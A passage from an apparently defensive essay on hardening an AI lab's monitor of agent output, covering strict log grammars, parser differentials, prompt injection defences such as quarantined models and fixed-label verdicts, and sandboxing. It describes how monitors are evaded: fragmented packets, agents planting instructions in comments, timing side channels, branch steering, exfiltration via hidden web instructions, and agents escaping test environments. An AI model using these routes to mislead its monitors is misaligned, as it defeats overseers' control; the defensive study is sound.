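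| Overcomplex format | The format goes beyond deterministic context-free | Adobe Reader, 2013: an image could move the drawing position outside its memory | A simpler format |
| Differing interpretations | Two programs read one input differently | Android, 2013: the signature checker and the installer saw different package contents | One parser for both |
| Incomplete specification | The standard leaves cases open | OpenSSL, 2016: vague rules for an obsolete way of agreeing keys | Define every field fully |
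| Overloaded field | One field has two meanings | NTP time service, 2015: the field naming a key could also switch authentication off | Add a separate field |
| Permissive processing | The program accepts input that breaks the rules | Heartbleed, 2014: OpenSSL answered requests that declared more data than they contained | Reject the input |

Heartbleed was the most damaging of these flaws. When a message declared a length greater than its actual length, OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, filled the gap in its reply with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords and private keys.

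The categories overlap. One certificate library reserved too little memory, which looks like an ordinary programming mistake. Momot and colleagues preferred to call the flaw an incomplete specification, because the library was processing a non-standard syntax whose specification was very hard to find and may never have existed.

They also reviewed all 47 security flaws that OpenSSL reported between January 2015 and June 2016, and judged that a design free of the seven errors would have prevented 35 of them. They attributed 13 of the 35 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to permissive processing. Most of the remaining 12 flaws involved cryptography or the timing of simultaneous operations. The reviewers already favoured the theory, and there is no way to test their judgements by rerunning OpenSSL's history with a different design. But the proportion would have to be badly wrong to change the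 conclusion that more of this cryptography library's flaws came from how it read input than from its cryptography.

### When two programs read the same input differently

A parser differential occurs when two programs interpret the same input differently. The best-known examples come from digital certificates. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server sends a certificate that contains the site's name and is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls that name. The browser trusts the name because the authority signed it, which is safe only if both read the same name in the certificate.

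Dan Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman compared how different libraries read unusual certificates, and by Momot and colleagues' count they demonstrated more than 20 differentials. In one, the name on the certificate contained a null, a character with the value zero. The certificate authority's software read the whole name, which ended in a domain the applicant controlled. Some browsers treated the null as the end of the name and read only the part before it, which could be a bank's address. An honest authority could therefore sign a certificate that let the applicant impersonate the bank. In another differential, a certificate listed several names, and OpenSSL returned only the first while Internet Explorer and Firefox accepted others as well. Another researcher found the null problem independently, but comparing whole parsers revealed how many related flaws there were.

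A monitor is particularly exposed to differentials because it always reads data meant for another program. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) tested four network monitors (RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and NFR) for this weakness. In two baseline tests, all four recognized a well-known attack on web servers in its ordinary form. Another 25 tests varied how the data arrived, so that the monitor might count data that the target computer had discarded or miss data that it had accepted. A skilled attacker could have evaded all four products completely. None of them recognized the attack when its packets arrived in fragments, although fragmentation is a normal feature of internet traffic that every receiving computer has to handle.

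Ptacek and Newsham did not test all the products equally. They had to borrow access to a customer's NetRanger and could not run seven of the 27 tests on it. NFR was a beta version of a general monitoring toolkit, which users could program to avoid some of the problems. Ptacek and Newsham also warned against treating the number of failed tests as a score. But the failure to handle fragments was so basic that they doubted whether the vendors had done any thorough testing. Other problems had no obvious solution, because a monitor that only watches the network cannot always determine which packets the recipient accepted.

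Paxson was working on the same problem for Bro at the same time, and *Subterfuge attacks* (Paxson, 1997) proposed raising an alarm whenever the data is inconsistent. Computers on the internet resend data that appears to have been lost, and a properly working sender always resends the same data. If the second copy differs from the first, the monitor can't determine which one the recipient kept, but it can report the difference. By 1999 Paxson was calling this only a partial defence, because he had also seen computers resend different data because of faults rather than attacks.

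He also proposed analysing every possible reading, which he called bifurcating analysis. Some systems erase a character when the user presses delete, and others when the user presses backspace. Bro could not determine which rule a remote system followed, so it applied both to each typed user name and checked all the resulting versions, up to three, against a list of sensitive accounts.

A monitor can check every possible reading of its input when there are few. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) showed that this fails when each new piece of data can be ambiguous on its own. If every piece has two readings, *n* pieces have 2^*n*, so thirty pieces have more than a billion. The paper proposed placing a "normalizer" in front of the monitor to rewrite traffic so that only one reading remained. For instance, if resent data disagreed with the original, the normalizer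 would replace it with the original, so the monitor and the recipient would see the same data. The paper identified more than 70 such rewrites, and acknowledged that some would break legitimate diagnostic tools and that attackers would target the normalizer too.

Sassaman and colleagues argued that adding a monitor to a weak system is not a viable solution, because it only replaces one undecidable problem, recognizing bad input, with another, matching the system's interpretation of that input. Their conclusion goes too far, since a problem that no algorithm solves in every case may still be easy in most of the cases that come up. But their argument is a good reason to avoid giving a monitor a separate interpretation of the input where a laboratory has the choice.

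A laboratory can often avoid having its monitor and another program parse the same input separately. It can unpack an agent's archive once and give the resulting files to both the monitor and the program that will use them, much as Android's developers eventually settled on one parser for packages. It can also apply a proposed code change to a copy of the project and have the monitor read the resulting files, so that safety doesn't depend on the monitor and the build system interpreting the change the same way.

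### A log record with a strict grammar

Suppose that a laboratory's own software, separate from the agent, records the commands the agent runs and sends the records to the monitor. Momot and colleagues ask that a specification define each field's meaning, content, length and place. A simple format could meet that standard as follows:

```
record  = number " " kind " " length " " text newline
number  = 6 digits
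kind    = "CMD" or "OUT"
length  = 3 digits
text    = printable characters, exactly as many as length declares
newline = one line-break character
```

The number counts records from the start of the session. CMD marks a command and OUT marks a line of output. Printable characters are the unaccented letters, the digits, common punctuation and the space. Here is a record that the grammar accepts:

```
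000042 CMD 013 ls -l reports
```

The recognizer reads six digits, a space, one of the two permitted words, another space, three digits and a third space. It now knows that the text has 13 characters. It reads 13, finds that all of them are printable, and checks that a line break comes next. Only then does it pass the record on, and the next program receives a number, a kind and a piece of text whose length it already knows. The following record is malformed:

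```
000043 CMD 040 ls -l reports
```

The record's length field declares 40 characters, but the fourteenth character is a line break. Line breaks are not printable characters, so the recognizer rejects the record before any other program has reserved memory for it or acted on any part of it. Heartbleed arose from the same kind of mismatch between declared and actual length.

The recognizer also rejects a length that is too small. If the record declared five characters, the recognizer would read "ls -l" and then find a space where the line break should be. Since text can never contain a line break, the declared length must end exactly at the line break, and the recognizer rejects any record where it doesn't. The recognizer can also find the start of the next record by skipping to the line break.

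That answers a concern in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012), which advises against length fields because one damaged value can make a program misread everything after it. The three-digit limit also helps because it caps the text at 999 characters. A machine with a fixed number of states can count down from there to zero, so this language is still regular despite its length field.

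A real format would also have to handle the line breaks and accented letters that commands often contain. The recorder could write these as pairs of hexadecimal digits, which would double the length. Long commands would need a wider length field. A programmer could write the recognizer with Hammer, a toolkit from the LangSec researchers that lets the code follow the grammar line by line, so a reviewer can compare the two.

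The laboratory can reject malformed records with little downside because it wrote the recorder. A malformed record in this log can only mean a bug in the recorder, damage in transit or tampering, and the laboratory would want to know about any of them. Bro's operators, by contrast, could not assume that abnormal traffic was hostile, because other people's computers often produced it in ordinary use.

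### Objections and the LangSec answers

A laboratory can design its own log records, but it cannot change most of the formats its agents have to work with, such as the PDFs its staff use. The LangSec approach is to define a safe subset of such a format. Robert Hansen and Patterson did this for SQL in 2005 with a tool named Dejector. It started from a set of queries that an application was supposed to make, removed every grammar rule that those queries did not need, and generated a recognizer for what was left. Sassaman and colleagues stress that Dejector used the PostgreSQL database's own grammar. Rival tools used a different one and so risked a parser differential between the checker and the database. The drawback was that each copy of Dejector worked with only one revision of PostgreSQL's parser.

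A laboratory could apply the same idea by accepting only spreadsheets without macros, or only archives that contain no links or other archives. The benefit depends on how much ordinary work fits within these limits. Restricting inputs is easy for an application that makes a few dozen kinds of database query, but much harder for a coding agent that may edit any file in a large project.

Another objection is that strict programs reject flawed input from honest senders. Jon Postel, who edited many early internet standards, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept, and his advice helped thousands of imperfect programs communicate. Sassaman and colleagues changed the second half to "Be definite about what you accept." They did not think Postel wanted programs to guess what damaged messages meant, since an early version of his principle covered only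 errors "where the meaning is still clear".

Their revision allows some tolerance. If a message has an unknown error code in a fixed-length field, a program can safely log it and carry on, because the code does not affect how it reads the rest of the message. Tolerating a wrong length field is dangerous because it changes how the program reads everything after it. If a laboratory must support a tool that writes slightly irregular files, Momot and colleagues suggest adding that irregularity to the grammar, so that reviewers can see exactly what the program accepts. They blame silent repair of faulty files for much of the trouble with PDF and Flash, since a checker cannot determine which defects the reading program will repair.

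I would still expect strictness to cause some friction.

Agents' tools write irregular files, just as people's tools do. But an agent can resubmit a rejected file in the right format within seconds, with little disruption to anyone, whereas a customer whose email bounces may not be able to fix and resend it.

The most serious objection is that a well-formed message can still do harm. The grammar above accepts this record as readily as the first one:

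```
000044 CMD 013 rm -r reports
```

This command deletes the folder that the earlier command listed. Even when the recognizer works correctly, the monitor still has to judge whether the agent should have run the command. Sassaman and colleagues write that a correct parser greatly reduces the attack surface but cannot make a system impossible to exploit. For example, the hostile Java archive could have passed any recognizer for Java archives and still run its code in the FireEye appliance's decompiler. A recognizer can also have flaws of its own, although it is small enough to review closely and, in some cases, to prove correct.

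### Which parts of an agent's output can have a strict format

A laboratory can require a strict format for much of what the hypothetical coding agent returns, and an even stricter one for the monitor's verdict.

| Material | How strict the format can be | What remains to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict passed to the dispatcher | Fully: one of three words | Whether the verdict is right |
| Command log | Fully, if separate software writes it | Whether the commands are harmful |
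| File names and paths | Fully: a short list of characters and a maximum length | Whether a name misleads its reader |
| Archive | Mostly: one format, no links or nested archives, limits on size | The files inside |
| Code change | Partly: exact layout and line counts, source code that parses | What the code does when it runs |
| PDFs, spreadsheets and images | Partly: a narrow subset, or refusal | Text and pictures in the accepted files |
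| Comments, explanations and messages | Hardly: only the character set and length | What the text means and how it affects its reader |

The strictest rows cover the dispatcher and the log store, which need the most protection. The dispatcher can block work or page staff, and the log store holds the evidence of what the agent did, so neither should have to parse complicated input. If the dispatcher accepts only three words, a model that has just read hostile text can still choose the wrong word, but it cannot pass the text along.

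Strict formats are harder to apply to source code. A recognizer can use a programming language's published grammar to reject files that do not parse, but predicting what an accepted program will do is undecidable in general, so the monitor has to rely on judgement, tests and limits on where the code may run. Comments and explanations have no grammar that separates safe text from harmful text, so a language model has to read them.

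## Language models as readers of untrusted text

The agent's comments, explanations and messages reach the monitor's language model almost exactly as the agent wrote them. This exposes the model to prompt injection, in which a model treats text it was given to read as an instruction. For example, if a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, an applicant might hide a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it. If the model follows that instruction, the applicant has changed the result without access to the recruiter's computers. An agent could similarly put instructions to the monitor in its comments.

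### Why a model cannot keep data apart from instructions

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns that the comparison is dangerous and argues that many security professionals wrongly assume the two work alike.

SQL injection has a complete solution, the parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database can only treat that text as data. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, but only after a decade of break-ins.

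A language model has no separate slot for untrusted text. The software around it joins the monitor's instructions and the agent's text into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from everything so far. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) writes this as *F*(*p* ‖ *d*), where the model *F* receives the prompt *p* followed by the data *d*, and nothing forces it to treat *d* differently from *p*.

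Developers can put markers around untrusted text or train a model to prioritize its operator's instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls markers and warnings useful but concludes that they do not create a hard security boundary. David C agrees that such measures make attacks harder but warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

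The NCSC article recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged user tricks into misusing its privileges on their behalf. David C doubts that anyone can fix this flaw in a language model, as programmers can in ordinary software, and so advises limiting what the model can do when it goes wrong. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. An AI laboratory would find this last advice hard to follow, since it has no other software that can judge whether a long code change matches its description.

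The LangSec remedy, full recognition, needs a definition of valid input. Five lines of grammar were enough for the log record in the previous section, but nobody can write an equivalent grammar for comments, because a monitor has to let comments influence it. For example, a comment may explain that a command deletes a folder so that the tests can start with an empty one. A good monitor treats that explanation as evidence, but a false explanation can have exactly the same grammar.

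A laboratory could run the model on each comment in advance, but the response would not show whether the comment had informed or misled the model. The laboratory also can't reuse the model's grammar the way Dejector reused PostgreSQL's, because the model learned how to interpret text during training and nobody has written the rules down. The next version may also interpret the same text differently.

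### A flaw in Google's log summaries

Google Cloud customers can ask an assistant called Gemini Cloud Assist to summarise their logs. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes a flaw the company found in this feature. A server's log includes text from whoever contacted the server, and the assistant could treat that text as instructions. An outsider could put a misleading link into the summary an administrator read, and could potentially misuse other services connected to the assistant. The administrator would see the full log entry only by clicking for more details.

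Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024, and Google said on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed it. The fix stopped the assistant from displaying working links in log summaries. According to Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025), this was one of three flaws the company found in Google's Gemini products, and Google has fixed all three.

The published repair limits what a misled summary can do, but it is not described as stopping the model from following text in a log. A programmer could not fix that as easily as Symantec could correct a length check. Anthropic's February system similarly used a tool to summarise the supervisor's flags for a researcher. Models that judge agents' actions are vulnerable too. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) found that text written to get past such a model sometimes led it to approve a harmful action.

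### A reader without tools, credentials or network access

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that injection will sometimes succeed. Its rule is that once a model has read untrusted input, the system around it must make it impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

For a monitor, this means that the model reading the agent's work should have no tools, so that it cannot run commands, edit files or page anyone. It should also be given no passwords or access keys, since a misled model could repeat them in its output, and no way to contact an address of its choosing. If the model runs on another company's servers, the software that calls it must connect to those servers, but the model itself does not need a web browser.

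The laboratory has to impose these limits before the model reads anything. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses proof-checking software to prove this for a class of agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text. The paper compares a real agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if injection reveals nothing about the user's private data beyond what the imaginary agent would reveal.

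According to Dongol's main theorem, an agent meets this standard if the controlling software permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could use, no later than the first untrusted read. In one insecure example, the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses its ability to send messages. An injected instruction can make the agent send the secret before then. A monitor that removed its reader's tools only after something looked suspicious would have the same weakness.

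The theorem assumes that each injected instruction makes a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It covers only information leaks. As Dongol points out, a system that refuses every action is trivially secure by this definition, so the builder has to check separately that the system still does its job.

These limits are easy to apply to a model that reads an item and returns a verdict, but harder to apply to an investigator like the one OpenAI uses for suspicious cases, which may need to look things up. A laboratory could give the investigator a read-only tool limited to the case's records, but this would expose those records to a misled model. Removing tools also does not protect against bugs in the software that runs the model, which require process sandboxes.

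### Quarantined and privileged models

An agent that needs tools can divide the work between two models. In the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a *privileged* model plans the work and uses the tools but never sees untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, passes material between them.

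Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of finding an email address in an untrusted document. The quarantined model finds the address, and the orchestrator stores it under a label such as $VAR. The privileged model can then instruct the orchestrator to send a message to $VAR without seeing the address itself, which the orchestrator fills in when sending. Text in the document therefore can't change the privileged model's instructions, though it can still make the quarantined model pick the wrong address.

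Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured how much this kind of separation helps. They collected 649 attacks that had succeeded against a single agent and repeated them against versions with different defences. Two attacks succeeded when the agent was split in two, with separate tools for each half, and 92 succeeded when a single agent was kept but its input was converted to a structured format. None succeeded when both defences were used. The attacks were chosen because they had worked on the undefended agent, so the experiment doesn't show how well the defences would work against attacks designed to defeat them.

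*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) takes the separation further with a system called CaMeL. Its privileged model writes a complete program for the task before anything reads untrusted data. A restricted interpreter then runs the program, calls the quarantined model where the program specifies a call, and enforces rules about where data may go.

Hempel and colleagues compared CaMeL with other defences on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks with injected instructions. The figures below are for agents running on GPT-4.1.

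| Defence | Injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Marking untrusted text as data | 49.2% | 81.7% |
| Repeating the user's task after the untrusted text | 44.6% | 87.6% |
| A separate model that detects injections | 9.5% | 40.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |

In tests by Hempel and colleagues, CaMeL stopped almost every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. They were comparing CaMeL with their own competing system, ran each configuration only once, and had no human available to approve actions that a defence had blocked. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL slow, averaging 81.7 seconds per task against 6.31 seconds for an undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) reports that reusing plans for common requests, and replacing the quarantined model with an ordinary parser where the data is already structured,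 can cut the time and the number of tokens by up to half.

The overhead is greater still when an agent has to react to what it finds. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model had to plan for every screen that might appear, so plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. They used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while Fides, a similar system that calls its planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

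Foerster and colleagues also found an attack that works despite the separation, which they call branch steering. For instance, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement can make the quarantined model report a real notice, and the agent then clicks on the advertisement. The agent never departs from its plan, because the plan already allowed for closing cookie notices. Cross-checking the quarantined model's answer with independent models did not reliably prevent this.

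A monitor should be able to avoid most of these drawbacks. CaMeL's agents complete fewer tasks largely because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do next. A monitor can put every item through the same steps, which its builders can write as ordinary code. The dispatcher from the first section then takes the privileged role, and the only language model in the pipeline is the quarantined one.

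To contain a misled reader, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest giving each file to a separate copy of the model. A hostile file can then spoil only the answer about itself. But some code changes are harmful only in combination, and a monitor that reads one file at a time will miss them. A laboratory could use both single-file readers and a reader that sees the whole change, and hold the change if any of them flags it. That would catch more harmful changes, but it would also require more computing and produce more false alarms.

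### Fixed-choice verdicts

Separating the models achieves little if the quarantined model can send free text to the program that acts. Jacob and colleagues allow the quarantined model to return only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. None of these can contain an instruction if the designer also limits how many values the model may return.

They built three agents on this principle and attacked each with injected instructions.

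| Agent | Injections that succeeded, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Meeting scheduling | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

In the shopping test, the quarantined model turned each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, which was all the agent needed. In the bug-fixing test, it turned each bug report into a category, a difficulty estimate and a list of suspicious places in the code. This left out much of what the reporter had written, so the agent fixed fewer bugs.

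A monitor's verdict can be one of a few fixed labels, because the dispatcher needs to know only what to do with the item. Suppose the laboratory has the labels "allow", "hold" and "escalate", and adds "unreadable" for items the model could not assess. The software that runs the model can restrict its output to these four labels by blocking every other token as it writes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this where the software supports it. Otherwise, they recommend checking the format and trying again if the check fails.

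Plain code should check the verdict in either case. The check accepts only four words, so a programmer can write it in a few lines and test it completely. It must also handle any other output safely. In KAIROS, the judging model has no tools, and the software treats a failed call or an answer it can't parse as a refusal. A monitor could similarly hold the item after such a failure. If it asks the model again instead, it should limit the number of attempts, because each one gives a hostile text another chance to work.

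If the laboratory keeps only the label, it loses the model's explanation. It can recover some of that value by letting the model also return a file number and a line number, so a reviewer knows where to look in the original. If it wants a written explanation as well, it can store that where the dispatcher never reads it.

### How much a misled reader can pass on

A reader that chooses one of four labels conveys at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits per verdict. Over a thousand verdicts, even a completely misled reader can therefore pass at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, to the dispatcher through its labels, however much hostile text it has read. That is about as much as two or three sentences of plain text.

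The limit rises quickly with extra fields.

| What the reader may return | Bits per verdict | Most that 1,000 verdicts can carry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of four labels | 2 | 250 bytes |
| A label, one of 64 files and one of 1,024 lines | 18 | 2,250 bytes |
| A label and 100 printable characters | About 659 | About 82,000 bytes |

The numbers in the middle row need upper limits, because a whole number of unlimited size can encode a text of any length. Even in the top row, 128 verdicts could encode a 32-byte encryption key, which is another reason to keep secrets away from the reader.

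The calculation counts only the labels, but someone who can see when each verdict arrives can also learn from the timing. Dongol gives an example in which a user approves the exact wording of a reply and an injected instruction tries to send a secret instead. The controlling software permits this only if the secret matches the approved reply. The same reply arrives either way, but it comes one step earlier if the secret matched, so only someone who can time the messages learns whether it did. Visible refusals and error messages can reveal more in the same way.

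If an observer could tell which of 16 time slots a monitor's verdict arrived in, each verdict could carry four more bits, and the limit for 1,000 verdicts would triple to 750 bytes. Releasing verdicts at fixed times would remove most of this extra capacity but would delay the agent's work.

The 250-byte limit restricts what a misled reader can pass on, but it does not make the reader's verdict correct. A wrong "allow" fits in two bits, and a single wrong "allow" may be all a hostile agent needs. Jacob and colleagues state that their method does not prevent deception. An attacker who can't give the privileged model orders may still get the quarantined model to send it false information in a valid format.

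### Records that the agent does not write

A monitor can rely less on its language model's judgement if it also has evidence from a source other than the agent. Programs must make requests to the operating system, called system calls, to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. Separate software can record these calls regardless of what the agent writes about its work.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built *AgentSight*, a recorder of this kind that runs outside the agent. It slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average. In one test, a software project's documentation led an agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent a file of account information to an outside server. The recorder captured everything from the agent's visit to the page to the outgoing connection. It combined 521 events into 37, which a second language model identified as an attack.

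That was a single staged attack, and the records alone would not have been conclusive. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that system calls look the same whether an agent is writing a data-analysis script or a malicious one. They therefore also gave the second model the agent's exchanges with its own language model, which restored the context but reintroduced untrusted text.

Plain rules can decide many cases without a language model. KAIROS runs an agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and inspects every change to the user's files and every network request before it takes effect outside. Its rules check whether the values that steer an action, such as the destination of a message, came from a trusted source, and whether the data may go there. When the rules can't approve an action, KAIROS refers it to a language model. Meanwhile, the agent can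 often continue with a provisional copy of its files, so the model can base its decision partly on what the agent did next.

On AgentDojo, the rules alone approved 83% of the actions in ordinary tasks. With the language model deciding the rest, 2.7% of injections succeeded and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks. When Hempel and colleagues removed the language model and refused every action the rules could not approve, the injection success rate did not measurably change, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks. So the rules provided nearly all the measured security, and the language model mainly allowed the agent to complete more tasks.

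Those results apply to an honest agent that an outsider has misled. KAIROS traces a value by looking for the same text in a trusted source, and its designers assume that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise what it sends. A laboratory that doesn't trust its agent can't make that assumption. Against a fully hostile agent, Hempel and colleagues guarantee only that every action must pass through the monitor, not that the monitor will judge it correctly.

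The most useful rules for the coding agent would therefore not depend on the content of its files. For example, they might forbid network access or changes outside one folder if the task does not need them. Plain code can check the system-call records for violations and hold the work if it finds one, even when the language model has returned "allow". The file names and command arguments in those records are still text that the agent chose, so the code should compare them with fixed lists and not ask a model what they mean.

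## Isolating analysis and passing on a simpler copy

Plain code can compare a folder name with a fixed list, but inspecting the contents of an archive requires a parser to unpack it, and any parser may have an undiscovered flaw. Isolation and conversion are defences that assume such a flaw exists. Isolation runs the parser where an attacker who takes it over can do little damage. Conversion gives the rest of the pipeline a new, simpler copy of the material, so that only the isolated parser opens the original.

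### How Microsoft split its scanner

Microsoft Defender originally did all its scanning in a service with the highest privileges on a Windows computer. In 2017 a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits showed that the scanning engine didn't need them. The researcher's program, described in *Microsoft didn’t sandbox Windows Defender, so I did*, opened a file and then started a second process with very few permissions. The second process loaded Defender's engine and scanned the file. At first the engine failed to start there, but only because of the Windows version that the program reported to it. The project took a few months, while the researcher was also learning a new programming language.

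Microsoft released its own sandbox for Defender in October 2018. Microsoft explained that Defender needs high privileges to inspect the whole computer, and that researchers inside and outside the company had found flaws in its parsers that could let an attacker run code. The company had not seen these flaws used in real attacks.

Microsoft's engineers divided Defender into a privileged service and a restricted *content process*. When a file needs checking, the service hands the job to the content process, which requests the parts of the file it needs, unpacks and parses them, and compares them with descriptions of known malware. The content process returns a result, and the service decides what to do. A hostile file that takes over the content process gains little access to the rest of the computer. Stevens noted in *Windows Defender's Sandbox* (2018) that an attacker would need a separate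 flaw to escape.

Performance was a major concern. Defender checks many files at the moment a program opens them, so a slow check holds up whoever is using the computer. Messages between the two processes take time, so Microsoft kept them few and sent them when they would cause the least delay, such as while the computer was already reading from the disk. The content process asks for pieces of a file because copying the whole file would be slower. The Trail of Bits program had avoided copying by giving its second process direct access to the open file. Microsoft couldn't do that in general, because sharing access would often have meant handing over significant privileges too. The 2017 demonstration proved that the engine could work in a sandbox, but a real product still needed most of the engineering.

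Microsoft kept disinfection in the privileged service. Disinfection tries to restore an infected program to its original state, and an attacker who controlled the content process could have misused it to alter the program in other ways. The same division makes sense for an AI monitor, where the process that parses an agent's code change should have no power to edit or merge it.

The sandbox still appears to be optional in 2026. According to Microsoft's current documentation, administrators turn it on by changing a system setting and restarting the computer. The documentation does not state the default outright, but Stone found in 2021 that Defender's emulator ran outside a sandbox by default. When the sandbox is off, the privileged service does the parsing itself. Microsoft may be cautious because it has to support a wide variety of computers. A laboratory that runs a monitor on its own servers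 can measure the delay a sandbox adds on that hardware, so it has less excuse to leave the sandbox off.

### What a parser shares with its host

The strength of a sandbox depends on what the parser inside it shares with the host, the computer it runs on. Defender's content process shares the Windows kernel. The process can make only some system calls, but a flaw in how the kernel handles any of them could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

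A container is a group of processes that Linux gives its own view of files, users and network connections, but all the containers on a computer share one kernel. *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024) describes how this affected Dangerzone, a program that journalists use to open documents from strangers. Its developers had cut off the container's network access and removed its special permissions. They also filtered its system calls, but the filter mostly blocked obscure calls and those meant for administrators, so an attacker who took over the document software could still look for flaws in much of the kernel.

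In version 0.7.0, Dangerzone's developers added gVisor, a substitute kernel from Google. The document software makes its system calls to gVisor, which carries out most of them itself. gVisor runs as an ordinary program on Linux, which blocks it from opening files, starting other programs or creating network connections. When the document software needs a file, gVisor sends the request to a separate helper, which checks it first. An attacker would have to break out of gVisor and then find a flaw in the small part of Linux that gVisor can still use. Google wrote gVisor in Go, a memory-safe language, and it is much smaller than Linux. Programs that make many system calls or move a lot of data run more slowly on gVisor.

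A virtual machine has its own kernel and shares only the hardware and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Métaireau and colleagues call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation. Dangerzone's developers had tried them but found them hard to maintain across Windows, Mac and Linux. A lightweight virtual machine omits most of the emulated devices that a full one has, such as a graphics card, so it starts faster and exposes less of the hypervisor's code.

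A disposable machine is a virtual machine that the host deletes after one job. Qubes OS, an operating system built around isolation, uses disposable machines to convert untrusted PDFs. Deleting the machine prevents a hostile file from leaving something behind that interferes with the next file, but it does not make the machine harder to break out of.

| Type of isolation | What the parser shares with its host | What an attacker must break next |
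| --- | --- | --- |
| Process sandbox | The kernel, through a restricted set of calls | The kernel, or the program that receives the result |
| Container | The kernel, often through a larger set of calls | The kernel |
| Container on gVisor | A small part of the kernel, reached only through gVisor | gVisor, then the kernel |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the hardware | The hypervisor |
| Lightweight virtual machine | A smaller hypervisor and the hardware | The hypervisor |
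| Disposable machine | The same as a virtual machine, for one job only | The hypervisor, before the job ends |

The table leaves out connections the builder adds on purpose. On a Mac, Dangerzone's containers run inside a Linux virtual machine, which The Eclectic Light Company's *How to open a suspicious document or app* (2026) describes as effective isolation. But Métaireau and colleagues warn that the kernel in such a machine can have access to the user's other files and network. An attacker who took over that kernel could read those files without attacking the hypervisor. AI agents have already escaped from test environments meant to be isolated, so a laboratory should check for shared folders, network routes and stored passwords before relying on any row of the table.

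### Chromium's Rule of 2

Isolating every program would be expensive, and the developers of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based, have a rule for deciding where they need it. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* lists three properties:

- the code handles untrustworthy input;
- its programmers wrote it in an unsafe language, such as C or C++;
- it runs with high privilege.

A piece of code may have any two of these properties, but the security team will generally refuse code with all three. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019 and compares it to his own warning about AI agents that combine private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out.

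The rule is mainly meant to prevent memory corruption. In March 2019, all but about five of Chromium's 130 publicly known critical flaws clearly involved memory corruption. Chromium's developers have followed the rule by using both safe languages and low privilege. They rewrote the browser's JSON parser in Rust, and they unpack downloaded ZIP files in a sandboxed process when checking them for malware.

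A monitor's input is untrustworthy because the agent wrote it, so each of the monitor's decoders must be written in a safe language or run with low privilege. Chromium does not count a library as safe if it only passes the work to unsafe code, as some Android image functions do even though they appear to be written in Java.

The dispatcher is in a better position because the verdict it reads can only be one of four words. Chromium makes an exception for input so simple that a programmer can be confident of parsing it without memory errors, whoever sent it. The verdict meets that description, so the dispatcher can have the privilege to block work even though the program sending it the verdict may be compromised. Chromium's developers stress that a correctly parsed value can still be dangerous, as a wrong "allow" would be.

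The rule is too lenient for monitors. It would have permitted Barracuda's screening module, which had high privileges but was written in a memory-safe language. Memory safety did not secure that module or FireEye's unprotected helper program for Java archives. Browser developers have good reason to concentrate on memory errors because browsers contain vast amounts of C++. A monitor's builder should aim for both a safe language and low privilege.

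Even Chromium's developers don't always manage to follow the rule. On Windows, the browser's network process is written in C++, reads untrusted data and doesn't run in a sandbox by default. Chromium's developers say that starting a new process for untrusted data sometimes takes too many resources. The rule has also kept developers from releasing some features.

### Attacks on iMessage after Apple added a sandbox

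Like a mail gateway, Apple's iMessage service has to parse messages from strangers before the phone's owner does anything. In iOS 14, Apple moved almost all of this parsing into a tightly restricted service called BlastDoor. The Hacker News (2021) reported that Apple wrote BlastDoor in Swift, a mostly memory-safe language.

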